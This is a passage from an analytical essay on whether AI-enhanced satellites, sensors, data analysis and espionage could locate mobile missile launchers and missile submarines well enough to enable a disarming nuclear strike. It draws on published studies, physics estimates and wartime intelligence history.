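*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) modelled an exchange of nuclear strikes rather than a search. Wu tested Chinese forces against a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in all three cases. He was assessing the forces as China had chosen to operate them, so his finding need not contradict Li's. In a talk on the model, Wu (2019) said that China puts political control of its weapons ahead of their survival. He also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could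 push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

The strongest case for a disarming strike assumes a surprise attack in peacetime, because launchers in garrison are fixed targets. In the 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale points out that tracking launchers matters only if the defender has raised its alert level and sent them out. The essay claims that satellites and AI image analysis could still find most of them, but concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

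MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, addressed the harder case of launchers that are already moving and hiding. He simulated constellations of radar satellites, the attacker's growing uncertainty about each launcher's location, and the pattern of warheads needed to cover the places it could be. He ran the model for a peer adversary and a weaker one, and found that tracking takes at least 50 satellites and costs a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures could still defeat the tracking.

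In the table below, the last two columns are judgements about the models, not results that their authors reported.

| Model | Main result | Effect of more satellites | Effect of better interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, China | 21 satellites cannot track launchers that take simple precautions | Large, because more satellites see each road from more angles | Moderate: it can reconnect a track after a short loss |
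| Lieber and Press, North Korea | Launchers are losing the protection of concealment | Moderate, because the country is small and aircraft can help | Large, because many kinds of data must be combined quickly |
| Wu, China | Retaliation was far from assured | Small for launchers in known garrisons | Small, for the same reason |
| MacDonald, peer and weaker adversaries | Tracking takes at least 50 satellites and is easy to defeat | Large, because launchers can move in the gaps | Moderate: it can narrow down where a lost launcher may be |

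### American and Chinese satellites in 2026

The number of satellites in these models no longer looks unrealistically large. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, said in 2025 that it had launched more than 200 satellites in about two years. The NRO and the US Space Force are developing satellites to track moving vehicles on the ground. The Space Force is also planning a radar constellation to follow aircraft and cruise missiles. The same fast-moving background makes this harder. Neither organisation has published how many satellites will track ground vehicles or the slowest vehicle they can detect, so outsiders can't tell how close the United States is to MacDonald's threshold of 50. Many of the satellites in orbit may carry cameras or radio receivers, which would not count towards that threshold.

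China has expanded just as quickly. In 2025 the US Space Force counted more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, whose sensors include cameras, radars and radio receivers. In 2023 China launched Ludi Tance-4, an imaging radar in an orbit almost 36,000 kilometres high that keeps it over the same part of the world. Chinese reports give its resolution as 20 metres, so a launcher would appear as about one dot. It also takes so long to form an image that a moving truck would blur away. The United States has no mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, so Chinese satellites matter more for finding Russian, Indian and North Korean launchers.

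Costs are also falling. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a French camera satellite of the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and had a resolution of 10 metres. One of Planet's sharper satellites weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and shows details twenty times finer. The price of reaching low orbit has fallen from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. MacDonald's estimate of a few hundred billion dollars may therefore be too high, although a radar that needs a 40-square-metre antenna cannot shrink as much as a camera has.

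### What analysis can add

Adding satellites to close the gaps would also enlarge the backlog of unexamined images. *AI and ISR*, an essay on an online forum, argues that this backlog has protected launchers until now, and that machine learning is unusually good at clearing it. That may be true for launchers that appear in the images, but analysis can only infer where launchers were during the hours when no satellite was in view.

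Greater intelligence can, for example, predict a launcher's route. Li describes a simple version of this planned for Discoverer II, an American project that Congress ended in 2000. When a vehicle it was following passed through a junction, the software would have placed a predicted track on every road leading out. If the vehicle vanished, the software would have marked that spot as a hiding place. Suppose a launcher passes two junctions during a gap in coverage, with three roads out of each. It could have taken any of nine routes, so a random guess has an 11% chance of being right. A program that had learned the crew's habits and could predict each turn with 80% accuracy would be right 64% of the time.

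Analysts can also learn from searches that find nothing. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be in either of two valleys. A satellite searches the first, where it would detect the launcher 80% of the time if it were there, and finds nothing. The chance that the launcher is in the first valley falls from 50% to 17%. An AI could keep a map of these probabilities for every launcher, update it after each pass and direct the next satellite to where a search would reduce the uncertainty most. The Stanton proposal describes tracking in much the same way, with the defender moving launchers to make their locations as uncertain as possible.

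Launchers also travel in convoys, and a program might recognise the whole convoy when it could not recognise the launcher. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that launchers need guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the launch crew separate from the warhead crew. Governments have reasons to develop such programs even if they never attack a launcher. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) says that the United States, China and Russia all use the hunt for mobile missiles as a model for bringing AI and data analysis into their kill chains.

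How much prediction helps an attacker depends on the launcher crews. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that existing studies implicitly assume crews will operate badly, and that simple changes in how they operate would keep the launchers safe today. Suppose a crew can choose among 100 hiding places, and the attacker can check 20 of them on each satellite pass and always recognises a launcher that is there. If the crew uses the same 20 places 80% of the time, a program that has learned this will find the launcher on 80% of passes. If the crew chooses at random, even a superintelligence will find it on only 20%. But a loaded DF-31 launcher weighs about 56 tonnes by Li's estimate, and not every bridge or forest track can take it. If an AI worked out from maps and old photographs that only 40 of the 100 places were usable, checking 20 of those would find the launcher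 on half of passes, even if the crew chose among them at random.

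## Whether unknown signatures or new sensors could reveal the forces

Hidden weapons can be found by means other than sound and radar. A missile submarine, which is about 170 metres of steel with a nuclear reactor inside, has signatures (traces by which a sensor can recognise a target) that a hydrophone cannot pick up. Stefanick lists its turbulent wake, the changes the wake makes to layers of warm and cold water, the distortion of the Earth's magnetic field, and electric fields from the different metals on the hull. He expects sound to remain the most important signature, but a superhuman intelligence might design much better sensors for the others or discover a signature that nobody has thought of.

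### Five questions about any signature

Anyone who proposes a new way to find submarines should be able to answer how strong the signal is at its source, how it weakens with distance, what natural noise resembles it, how large the sensor has to be, and how much area the sensor can cover in a day. These questions overlap with Buff's list of limits on every sensor, which he meant to cover even technologies that nobody has invented yet.

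How much a better sensor extends detection range depends on how quickly the signal weakens with distance. In the earlier sonar table, a tenfold (10 dB) gain roughly tripled the range. Several of the other signals weaken faster than sound, so the same gain would extend their range less.

### Magnetic fields and quantum sensors

A steel hull in the Earth's magnetic field becomes a weak magnet. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, calculated the strength of that magnet for the Columbia class, the next American missile submarine. In his example its magnetic moment is between one and two million ampere-square metres, and it is largest when the hull points along the Earth's field. Far from the submarine, the field it adds is at most

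B = μ₀m ÷ (2πr³),

where m is the magnetic moment, r is the distance and μ₀ is a constant of nature. With a moment of one million, the field is 0.2 nanotesla at a distance of 1 kilometre. The Earth's own field is roughly 50,000 nanotesla, about 250,000 times as strong.

A submarine's magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so a magnetometer that is ten times as sensitive has only 2.15 times the range. Ten times the range takes a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity. The cube law also limits how much a submarine gains by masking its field. Lisman (2019), in *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, reports that onboard electromagnets can mask 99% of a submarine's magnetic signature, which would cut the detection range by a factor of only 4.6.

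Coy points out that navies already have quantum magnetometers, which measure how a magnetic field affects atoms or superconducting circuits, although news reports often describe them as a coming breakthrough. One that the Canadian company CAE makes for American anti-submarine helicopters uses the spins of helium atoms. This type of instrument has internal noise of about 0.001 nanotesla or less when it averages over a second, and CAE claims a detection range of 1,200 metres.

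The table applies the formula to that detector and to several other figures that Coy gives for sensitivity or noise.

| Weakest usable field | Where the figure comes from | Range | Sensors to cover 10 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 nT | The range that CAE claims | 1.2 km | 2.2 million |
| 0.01 nT | Noise left after processing, in a study of an airborne detector | 2.7 km | 430,000 |
| 0.001 nT | Internal noise of a detector like CAE's | 5.8 km | 93,000 |
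| 0.0001 nT | Fields that hospital scanners measure around the brain | 12.6 km | 20,000 |
| 0.0000001 nT | The most sensitive laboratory type | 126 km | 200 |

Outside noise limits the helicopter's detector, which is already about a hundred times as sensitive as its claimed range requires. The noise comes from solar storms, iron in the seabed, shipwrecks, the metal of the aircraft, and salt water moving through the Earth's field. People who write about new sensors often ignore this noise when they calculate a distance from a laboratory sensitivity, like those in the last two rows, and treat it as a range at sea. The laboratory sensor in the last row works only inside a magnetic shield, which would keep out the submarine's field along with the Earth's.

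Coy puts the upper limit for quantum magnetometers in the near future at about 10 kilometres. He thinks the main difficulty is telling which source caused a tiny change in the field. That is partly a problem of analysis, so AI could help. If a program removed all the outside noise and left only the instrument's own, the range would rise from 1.2 to 5.8 kilometres and the attacker would need about 24 times fewer sensors. No program could remove all of it, because some of the noise looks just like a submarine's signal. Carrying two magnetometers a short distance apart and subtracting one reading from the other can partly solve this, because it cancels noise that affects both. However, the difference between the readings falls with the fourth power of the distance to the submarine, so a tenfold improvement in measuring it adds only 78% to the range.

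A range of 1.2 kilometres also makes searching slow, because the sweep width is about 2.4 kilometres. That is close to the sweep width of the patrol aircraft that had a 1% chance of finding a submarine in a million square kilometres in ten hours. Making the whole system ten times as sensitive, noise included, would raise that chance to about 2%. Coy cites an estimate that making the oceans transparent would take a million floating detectors with a range of 10 kilometres, which would cover nearly all the world's oceans. Covering the 10 million square kilometres in the earlier examples would take 32,000, the same number as for hydrophones with that range.

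### Laser light

Blue-green light travels through seawater better than other colours, so a laser on an aircraft or satellite can illuminate objects below the surface. The submarine shows up as an early reflection, or as a dark gap in the light that the water scatters back. But seawater removes a fixed share of the light with every metre. At an attenuation of 0.03 per metre, which is typical of very clear ocean, the share that survives the trip to depth d and back is

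exp(−2 × 0.03 × d).

Each further 100 metres of depth therefore weakens the signal by a factor of about 400. A system ten times as sensitive can detect objects only 38 metres deeper, or 12 metres deeper in coastal water with an attenuation of 0.1 per metre.

Lisman gives 200 metres as the present limit and mentions projections of 500 metres, based on China's Guanlan project. The 200-metre figure comes from a US Navy system for finding mines near the surface, so it may be too high. Going from 200 to 500 metres would take a 66-million-fold improvement even in very clear water.

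No analysis could make up the difference, because almost no light returns from a deep submarine. Suppose a satellite 500 kilometres up fires a pulse of one joule, the hull reflects 5% of the light that reaches it, and a mirror 1 metre across collects what returns. If the water absorbed nothing, the mirror would catch about 120,000 photons from each pulse. With absorption, it would catch about 300 from a submarine 100 metres down, fewer than one on average from 200 metres, and about one for every 90 million pulses from 500 metres. The dark gap is no easier to see, because it shows only if light returns from the water around the submarine.

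An aircraft at 500 metres would collect a million times as many photons as the satellite, so in principle it could detect a submarine about 230 metres deeper. But light scattered by the water above the submarine would hide much of that signal, and the aircraft covers less ocean.

The satellite would also be slow. If each pulse lights a spot 50 metres square, 10 million square kilometres contain 4 billion spots. At 10,000 pulses a second, one satellite would need 4.6 days of firing to light each spot once. Since it is over that area only about 2% of the time, covering the area once would take almost eight months. Lisman also suggests putting lasers on swarms of underwater drones, but water absorbs light equally quickly in every direction, so a drone would have to come within a few hundred metres of a submarine at most.

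Some light comes from the sea itself, because many plankton glow when turbulence disturbs them. Lisman recounts that in 1918 a German submarine passed through glowing plankton in the Strait of Gibraltar, and Allied forces spotted and destroyed it. This light crosses the water only once, so 100 metres of water dims it by a factor of 20, compared with 400 for light that must travel down and back. But the glow is visible only in the dark, and whales and shoals of fish also set it off. The American and Soviet navies both studied detecting submarines this way, and Lisman found no sign that the US Navy was still openly funding the work by 2014.

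### Wakes

A moving submarine slightly raises the surface above it. Lisman, citing an earlier book by Stefanick, gives a rise of 1.6 centimetres for an American missile submarine moving at 36 kilometres an hour at a depth of 100 metres. The rise grows with the square of the speed, so at 9 kilometres an hour, a more likely speed on patrol, it is about 1 millimetre. At that speed and a depth of 200 metres, it is about 0.2 millimetres.

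The hump that a submarine raises on the sea surface is about 1 millimetre high, and ordinary waves are a thousand times higher. Lisman hopes that lasers will detect the hump better than radar does, and notes that NASA's ICESat-2 satellite measures the height of ice to within 2.5 centimetres. If each reading of the sea surface had that error, it would take more than 600 independent readings of the same hump to reduce the error to 1 millimetre, the height of the hump itself. The hump would also move with the submarine while those readings were being taken.

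Ships also trail a V-shaped pattern of surface waves called a Kelvin wake. For a submerged vessel, the height of these waves includes the factor

exp(−gh/u²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the depth and u is the speed. For a submarine 100 metres down, the factor is about 1/18,000 at 10 metres a second. At 2.5 metres a second it is about 10⁻⁶⁸, so in practice there is no such wake.

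EurAsian Times' *U.S. Nuke Submarines Under Chinese Thumb?* reports that researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an say they can detect even the quietest submarines by the magnetic fields of their wakes. Wakes do produce such fields, because seawater conducts electricity and moving it through the Earth's magnetic field creates weak currents with a magnetic field of their own. But natural waves produce them too. 19FortyFive's *China’s Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* describes two emerging but unproven tools, a quantum sensor carried by a drone and a system that tracks magnetic signals from Kelvin wakes. By the formula above, a system that relied on Kelvin wakes would work only against submarines moving fast or near the surface.

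A slow, deep submarine leaves a different kind of wake. The submarine mixes water of different densities, and as the layers settle again they produce internal waves that travel along the boundaries between them. If the currents from these waves reach the surface, they bunch up or smooth out the small ripples that reflect radar. Lisman notes that in 1978 NASA's Seasat satellite showed that radar in orbit could map wave patterns and even features of the seabed. The seabed features were visible because currents flowing over them change the surface.

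Trials have shown that radar can detect internal wakes in favourable conditions. Around 1990, British and American researchers sailed ships along Loch Linnhe, a Scottish sea loch, and radar images of the surface showed narrow V-shaped internal wakes. Fresh water lay on top of salt water there, and the boundary was only a few metres down, near the depth of the ships' hulls. In the open ocean the boundary is usually deeper and less sharp, and a missile submarine can stay well below it. Strong winds hide the pattern under larger waves, and a flat calm leaves no ripples for the currents to change. Tides flowing over underwater ridges also produce internal waves, which cause false alarms.

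Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect a submarine's effects on the sea surface, but he knows of no evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines moving slowly at great depth. Sanchez likewise found no real gain from sensors in space.

Wakes last, which greatly favours the searcher. If a wake remains detectable for five hours behind a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, it forms a line 50 kilometres long. If crossing that line anywhere is enough to detect it, the average sweep width is about 32 kilometres, more than ten times that of the magnetic detector. Some Soviet attack submarines carried instruments that sampled the water for wakes. A submarine searching this way has to cross the wake at the right depth and recognise it, and public sources do not establish how long a slow submarine's wake remains recognisable. Among the known signatures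 other than sound, wakes are probably where better analysis could help most, because the signal is complicated and poorly understood.

### Antineutrinos and radiation from warheads

Nuclear reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that interact with matter so rarely that almost all of them pass through a hull, the sea and even the Earth. No shield can stop them, but detectors also catch very few.

Results from KamLAND, a detector under a Japanese mountain, give an idea of the numbers. In its first published run it recorded 54 antineutrinos in 145 days, using about 400 tonnes of liquid. They came mostly from power stations around 180 kilometres away, with a total heat output of roughly 70 gigawatts. A missile submarine's reactor produces perhaps 0.2 gigawatts at full power. The count is proportional to the reactor's power and the detector's mass, and it falls with the square of the distance.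 A 1,000-tonne detector 100 kilometres from the submarine would therefore record

(54 ÷ 145) × (1,000 ÷ 400) × (180 ÷ 100)² × (0.2 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.009 a day,

or one antineutrino about every four months. On a slow patrol the reactor might run at a tenth of full power, which means one every three years. Recording ten a day at that power would take about 12 million tonnes of detector. There is also background from other reactors. A 3-gigawatt power station 1,200 kilometres away would produce as many counts as the submarine at 100.

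Greater intelligence can do little to reduce the detector mass needed. Existing detectors already record most of the antineutrinos that react in the part of the liquid they use, and the number that react depends on how many atomic nuclei the detector contains. Using heavy nuclei can raise the count per tonne by perhaps tens of times, but each reaction then leaves much less energy to measure.

The plutonium in a mobile missile's warhead emits neutrons and gamma rays. In a joint experiment with American scientists in the Black Sea in 1989, a Soviet team flew a neutron detector past a cruiser carrying a nuclear missile and detected the warhead from several tens of metres away. Air absorbs most of this radiation within a few hundred metres, so a satellite can't detect it. If someone could hide a sensor beside a road, it might detect a loaded launcher driving past.

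### The argument from what nobody has discovered

All these calculations concern known signatures. Buff grants that breakthroughs in detection have happened repeatedly, citing early sonar, magnetic detection and SOSUS. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum Sensors and Submarine Invulnerability* (2023) points to stealth aircraft, for which American engineers in the 1970s had to cut radar reflection by a factor of 10,000. They succeeded in time for the F-117 to bomb Iraq in 1991. According to the article, quantum sensors are unlikely to threaten deterrence, but it warns that technology often advances faster than people expect and that AI could speed up this field.

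AI systems now produce original mathematics, and some design scientific instruments. In 2025 a group of physicists reported that their program, Urania, had found layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that should outperform the best human designs. The best reason to expect a surprising discovery is that a superhuman AI could look for overlooked effects across acoustics, chemistry and marine biology together, and no human specialist has mastered all three.

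The F-117 stealth aircraft suggests that surprises may come from better thinking about known physics. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published equations for how radar waves scatter from edges. An engineer at Lockheed later realised that a computer could use them to shape an aircraft that was hard for radar to detect, so the advance helped the side that hides.

Entirely new physics is a much less likely source of unknown signatures. Of the four known forces, two act only over distances smaller than an atom, which leaves electromagnetism and gravity. A submerged submarine weighs as much as the water it displaces, so from far away its gravitational pull is almost the same as that water's would be. Experiments have shown that any undiscovered long-range force on ordinary matter must be weaker than gravity. Otherwise, a submarine can only send out known particles and waves or change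 the water it passes through. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) lists eight kinds of signal for future sensors: sound, magnetism, gravity, pressure waves and turbulence, light and heat, particles from the reactor, chemicals, and effects on living things.

The last few leave the most room for surprise, because nobody can calculate from basic laws exactly how a passing submarine affects the sea's chemistry and plankton. AI might also combine signals that are individually too weak to detect. If ten independent signals were equally strong relative to their noise, combining them would be like having one signal with ten times the power. If they all weakened with distance as a magnetic field does, this would extend the detection range by 47%.

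A discovery of this kind also needs experiments. To show that plankton retain a trace of a submarine, for example, researchers have to take measurements behind a real one, in different seas and seasons. A navy can do this secretly with its own submarines, but it then has to build and deploy the sensors. Near the end of the Second World War, American scientists used the deep sound channel to hear a small explosion more than 1,400 kilometres away, but the first SOSUS station did not open until 1954.

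Outsiders might never hear of such a discovery. Lisman notes that little unclassified work on detecting wakes with lasers has been published since the 1990s, which could mean that the idea failed or that it became secret. Navies' purchases provide some indirect evidence. The United States is spending well over $100 billion on new missile submarines that will serve into the 2070s, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of a practical way to find them. This spending is weaker evidence about what a rival may have discovered in secret.

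### How the Australian forecast reached 80%

In the Australian National University's forecast for the 2050s, Bradbury and colleagues estimated an 80% probability that the oceans would be "transparent", meaning that sensors could pick out large, unusual objects such as submarines.

The researchers began with a workshop in May 2019. Besides the main question, they chose ten issues, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and the ability of submarines to avoid detection. Each issue had two possible outcomes, both starting at 50%. The researchers then judged how strongly each issue would influence others, and set every link at either 75% or 90%. They added evidence from 16 publications, rating how reliable each one was and how likely it made a given outcome. A program called Intelfuze combined these judgements using subjective logic, a form of probability theory that also tracks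 how uncertain each probability is.

The model's estimate fell to 71% for an adversary of the West that lacked favourable geography, and rose to 88% when the researchers left out progress in avoiding detection. They concluded from this that counter-detection would matter much less than it did in the Cold War.

The forecast looks far enough ahead to cover submarines that enter service in the 2030s, and it rightly considers many technologies together, but its evidence is much weaker than the figure of 80% suggests. One paper used to support the claim that new sensors will detect the next generation of quiet submarines detected sharks from the DNA they leave in the water. The researchers judged that this paper made detection of the submarines 90% likely, and they gave the same figure to a paper on traces of hydrocarbons in seawater. They judged that two papers on antineutrino detectors made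 it 65% likely, although a submarine would produce tiny counts in such detectors. A single 2015 report by Clark supplies evidence on eight of the ten issues, and it favours the searcher on seven of those. The model does not include a detection range, a search area or a number of sensors.

In the model, each technology also raises the probability separately, although a working network would need several of them at once. Suppose the network needs good enough batteries, communications, computing, ocean models and new sensors, and a state able to combine them. If each of the six is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance of having all six is 53%, before accounting for any response from the submarines.

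American missile submarines have patrolled since 1960, and no publicly known method can find them reliably. Naughton and Brixey-Williams nonetheless argue that analysts should stop assuming that missile submarines will always be invulnerable. A cruder estimate of the chance that such a method emerges comes from Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). For the 66 years since 1960 and the 29 years to 2055, that gives a 30% chance of a reliable method by 2055.

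If AI did a century's worth of research in ten of those 29 years, the same rule would give 64%. Both figures are probably too high, because physics may allow no such method, and sensors would still have to be deployed at sea after a discovery. The difference between the figures depends entirely on how much AI can speed up research, including the experiments at sea.

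## Learning positions by espionage and intercepted communications

An attacker would not need a new sensor if the adversary's own messages revealed where its submarines and launchers were. The signals in the previous sections weaken with distance, but a stolen position is equally accurate however far away the attacker is. In the Second World War, German submarines (U-boats) reported their positions in just six characters, two letters and four digits, which marked a square of sea about 11 kilometres across. Reading one such report could shrink a search from 10 million square kilometres to about 120. Under Koopman's law, one aircraft searching the smaller area would be as effective as about 80,000 searching the larger one.

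This is probably the best argument for regarding intelligence as decisive, because deciphering, translating and drawing inferences are all mental work.

### How the Allies read U-boat messages

*Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, describes the main historical case. During the war, Beesly and Knowles served in the British and American offices that tracked U-boats, and Rohwer served in the German navy. The U-boats hunted in packs, which Admiral Dönitz directed by radio from France. A boat had to report when it reached the Atlantic, and Dönitz then radioed it a point to steer for and a place in a patrol line across the convoys' path. The Germans enciphered these messages on the Enigma machine and changed its settings every day. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began to read the main naval cipher after the capture in May 1941 of a U-boat with its machine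 and instructions. Naval staffs then steered convoys around the patrol lines.

Rohwer's figures show how much this helped:

| Period | How soon the Allies read the messages | Convoys that U-boats intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | At once | 4% |
| September–December 1941 | After a short delay | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | Not at all until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often at once | 20% |

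The blackout of 1942 began when the Atlantic U-boats received a new cipher, which Bletchley Park could not break until December. The blackout mattered little at first, because the U-boats were operating alone off the American coast and needed radio less. When they returned to the convoy routes that summer, they intercepted about a third of all convoys. In January 1943, with the Allies reading the messages again, the share fell to a fifth, even though the average number of U-boats had risen from 24 to 40. Winter storms may explain some of that fall.

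According to the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, convoy losses in the second half of 1942 were three times those of a year earlier, partly because of the blackout. The Naval Historical Review notes that the Germans were also having success against British naval ciphers then, so the blackout probably does not account for the whole increase.

Deciphered messages soon lost their value. Beesly said those more than 48 hours old were usually useful only as background, and in early 1943 the delay in deciphering varied from nothing to ten days. In February 1943 the Allies twice diverted convoy ON 166 around a patrol line. The Germans, who were reading the convoy's orders, ordered another line, and Bletchley Park deciphered that order a day later, which was too late. The U-boats sank 15 ships. Good information could also fail by chance. In October 1941 the British knew exactly where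 a group of U-boats was assembling and steered convoy SC 48 clear of it, but a U-boat heading for a new position ran into the convoy anyway. It called in others, and the convoy lost nine ships.

The codebreakers also relied on ships and aircraft to sink the U-boats. Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, counts 713 U-boats destroyed, of which warships sank 240, aircraft 243, and the two together 84. He considers secret information secondary and thinks the Allies could have won without the codebreakers. Rohwer ranks codebreaking first among the causes of the victory in spring 1943, but he too expected that the Allies would eventually have won without it, perhaps many months later. HistoryNet describes the decrypts as making the most of the radar, sonar and long-range aircraft that the Allies already had. In kill-chain terms, codebreaking raised the chance of detection, but escorts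 and aircraft still had to carry out the remaining steps.

The Allies' task was easier than a disarming strike. Often they only had to avoid the U-boats, and a convoy that passes 100 kilometres from a patrol line is safe even if the line's reported position is somewhat wrong. They could also sink U-boats one at a time over several years, while a disarming strike would have to destroy nearly all the enemy's missile submarines at once.

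In the second half of 1944, U-boats went back to hunting alone and signalled far less. Beesly recalled that information from codebreaking, radio direction-finding and aircraft then "decreased alarmingly". A missile submarine on patrol behaves more like those U-boats than like the wolf packs of 1943.

### What the United States learned about Soviet forces

Outside experts have underestimated secret intelligence collection before. In the 1950s most analysts at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, believed that the United States did not know where the Soviet Union kept its bombers. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, recount that the United States already had much of this information. Some of it came from a programme that questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Long and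 Green argue that later analysts also underestimated how much the United States knew about the locations of submarines and mobile launchers.

The US Navy combined intercepted communications with acoustic tracking and satellite images in a daily report on where each Soviet submarine was. How much the intercepts contributed is still secret.

The evidence on launchers is more suggestive. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, the programme was required to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the force. Meeting that requirement would still have left a quarter to a half of the launchers. That would satisfy the damage-limitation school but not those who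 think a strike is worthwhile only if it is nearly complete.

Mobile launchers probably produce more communications to intercept than submarines do. They travel with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, which may communicate by radio. Long and Green also think crews would have to report their location periodically, because a small armed group could overrun a launcher. Satellites alone could locate a transmitter only to within an area several kilometres across. But if analysts could decipher a report that named a launch site, and knew from long observation which site the name referred to, they would have the exact position. Long and Green cite a Russian officer's account, based on Western press reports, that the United States located Soviet rail-mobile missiles this way in the 1980s.

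Crews can avoid radio by using telephone lines and couriers, as Iraq's Scud crews did in 1991, but Long and Green argue that this would severely hamper a nuclear force. Launchers would have to stay near telephone lines or agreed meeting places, orders would arrive slowly, and an attack on the lines or the leadership could cut off the whole force. A government could authorise crews to fire without orders, but even governments under serious threat have been reluctant to do so. The states that insist most on controlling their weapons may therefore reveal the most through their communications. Wu finds that China puts political control of its weapons ahead of their survival, which suggests that its launchers could be located through intercepted communications unless these are unusually well protected.

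Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but warns that critics will object to how often it relies on words such as "surely", "likely" and "could have". The objection is fair. Censors have blacked out the NSA history's two pages on mobile missiles, so they show that the agency worked on the problem but not whether it solved it. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time. They do establish that calculations based only on radar satellites, such as Li's, leave out an important source of information.

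### The Walker ring and the undersea cables

John Walker, who had run the radio room of an American missile submarine, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 and sold a list of settings for a cipher machine. *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014) recounts that he and three accomplices supplied such lists, along with war plans and technical manuals, until the FBI arrested him in 1985. According to a Soviet defector cited in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997), the settings let Soviet codebreakers decipher more than a million messages.

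The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Walker and one accomplice had access to messages to and from American missile submarines. *Assessing harm from spying case* (1985) raised the possibility that the ring had given the Soviet Union clues to the submarines' locations. But no public evidence shows that the Soviet navy ever found them this way. Walker delivered his material only about twice a year, and his Soviet handlers declined his offer to deliver it more often. Smith thinks many of the messages were months old by the time anyone in Moscow read them.

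Smith thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned about its own inferiority in technology and tactics, and about the next generation of American weapons and sensors. Boris Solomatin, the Soviet officer who recruited Walker, said the material helped his side understand how the American military "actually thinks". Soviet ships also kept appearing at the right place and time to watch American exercises, so the material may have revealed plans too.

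The United States obtained similar information from cables on the seabed. In the 1970s its submarines began tapping a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and they reportedly tapped another in the Barents Sea. According to Long and Green, the taps produced an enormous amount of information about the tactics and timing of Soviet patrols and maintenance problems. But the information was not live, because a submarine had to return to collect the recordings. Later taps could store a year's worth between visits, according to Hackaday's *Spytech* (2026). The Okhotsk operation failed because Ronald Pelton, a bankrupt former NSA employee, sold its secret. *The Mission Behind Operation Ivy Bells and How It Was Discovered* gives the price as $35,000.

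Old information can still change how a navy fights. Ford and Rosenberg, in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, argue that secret information helped lead the United States to revise its naval strategy completely. The new strategy explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines.

The victims were slow to realise what they had lost. Dönitz suspected several times that something was wrong, but the service responsible for the ciphers carried out the investigations. American investigators tended to blame careless talk. Smith thinks both navies believed their communications were secure partly because the alternative was too damaging to contemplate. Espionage may also be harder to notice than a rival filling the sea with sensors. Walker spied for 17 years before his former wife reported him.

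### What there is to steal

Secrets about hidden forces differ greatly in how long they remain useful:

| Secret | What the attacker learns | How long it is useful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and procedures | How much noise a submarine makes, or where launchers can hide | Years or decades | The Walker ring |
| Schedule | When a submarine sails and which area it patrols | Weeks or months | A list of planned patrols |
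| Live position | Where to send a weapon | Minutes or hours | A U-boat's position report |

For missile submarines, the current position is the hardest to steal because the crew has little reason to report it. On patrol, the submarine receives messages but normally sends none. Shore stations broadcast at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate a short way into seawater, and the submarine listens with a long trailing antenna or a buoy. The broadcast covers a whole ocean, so intercepting it does not reveal where the receiver is. USNI News notes that even in the 1960s, Walker's long patrols included only a handful of brief communications with home.

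A few officers ashore know which patrol area a submarine has been assigned, and the captain decides where to go within it. The submarine's exact position may be recorded only on board, where few of the crew know it. Someone who read every naval file on land might therefore learn only the boundaries of the patrol area.

Knowing those boundaries would still help. If one submarine's area covered a tenth of the 10 million square kilometres in the earlier example, the attacker would need 3,200 fixed sensors to find it instead of 32,000. But if ten submarines each patrolled a different tenth, finding all of them would still take 32,000. A sailing date might help more, since the attacker would know when to have an attack submarine waiting outside the port.

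Even an exact position soon goes out of date. The table below shows how quickly the search area grows if the submarine moves at 5 knots, or 9.3 kilometres an hour. The last column shows the highest chance that one patrol aircraft sweeping 1,000 square kilometres an hour will detect the submarine, however long it searches after arriving. These figures come from the earlier formula for a fleeing target.

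| Time between the known position and the aircraft's arrival | Distance the submarine can cover | Area | Highest chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 km | 270 km² | 98% |
| 10 hours | 93 km | 27,000 km² | 31% |
| 24 hours | 222 km | 155,000 km² | 14% |
| 48 hours | 444 km | 620,000 km² | 7% |
| 1 week | 1,556 km | 7.6 million km² | 2% |

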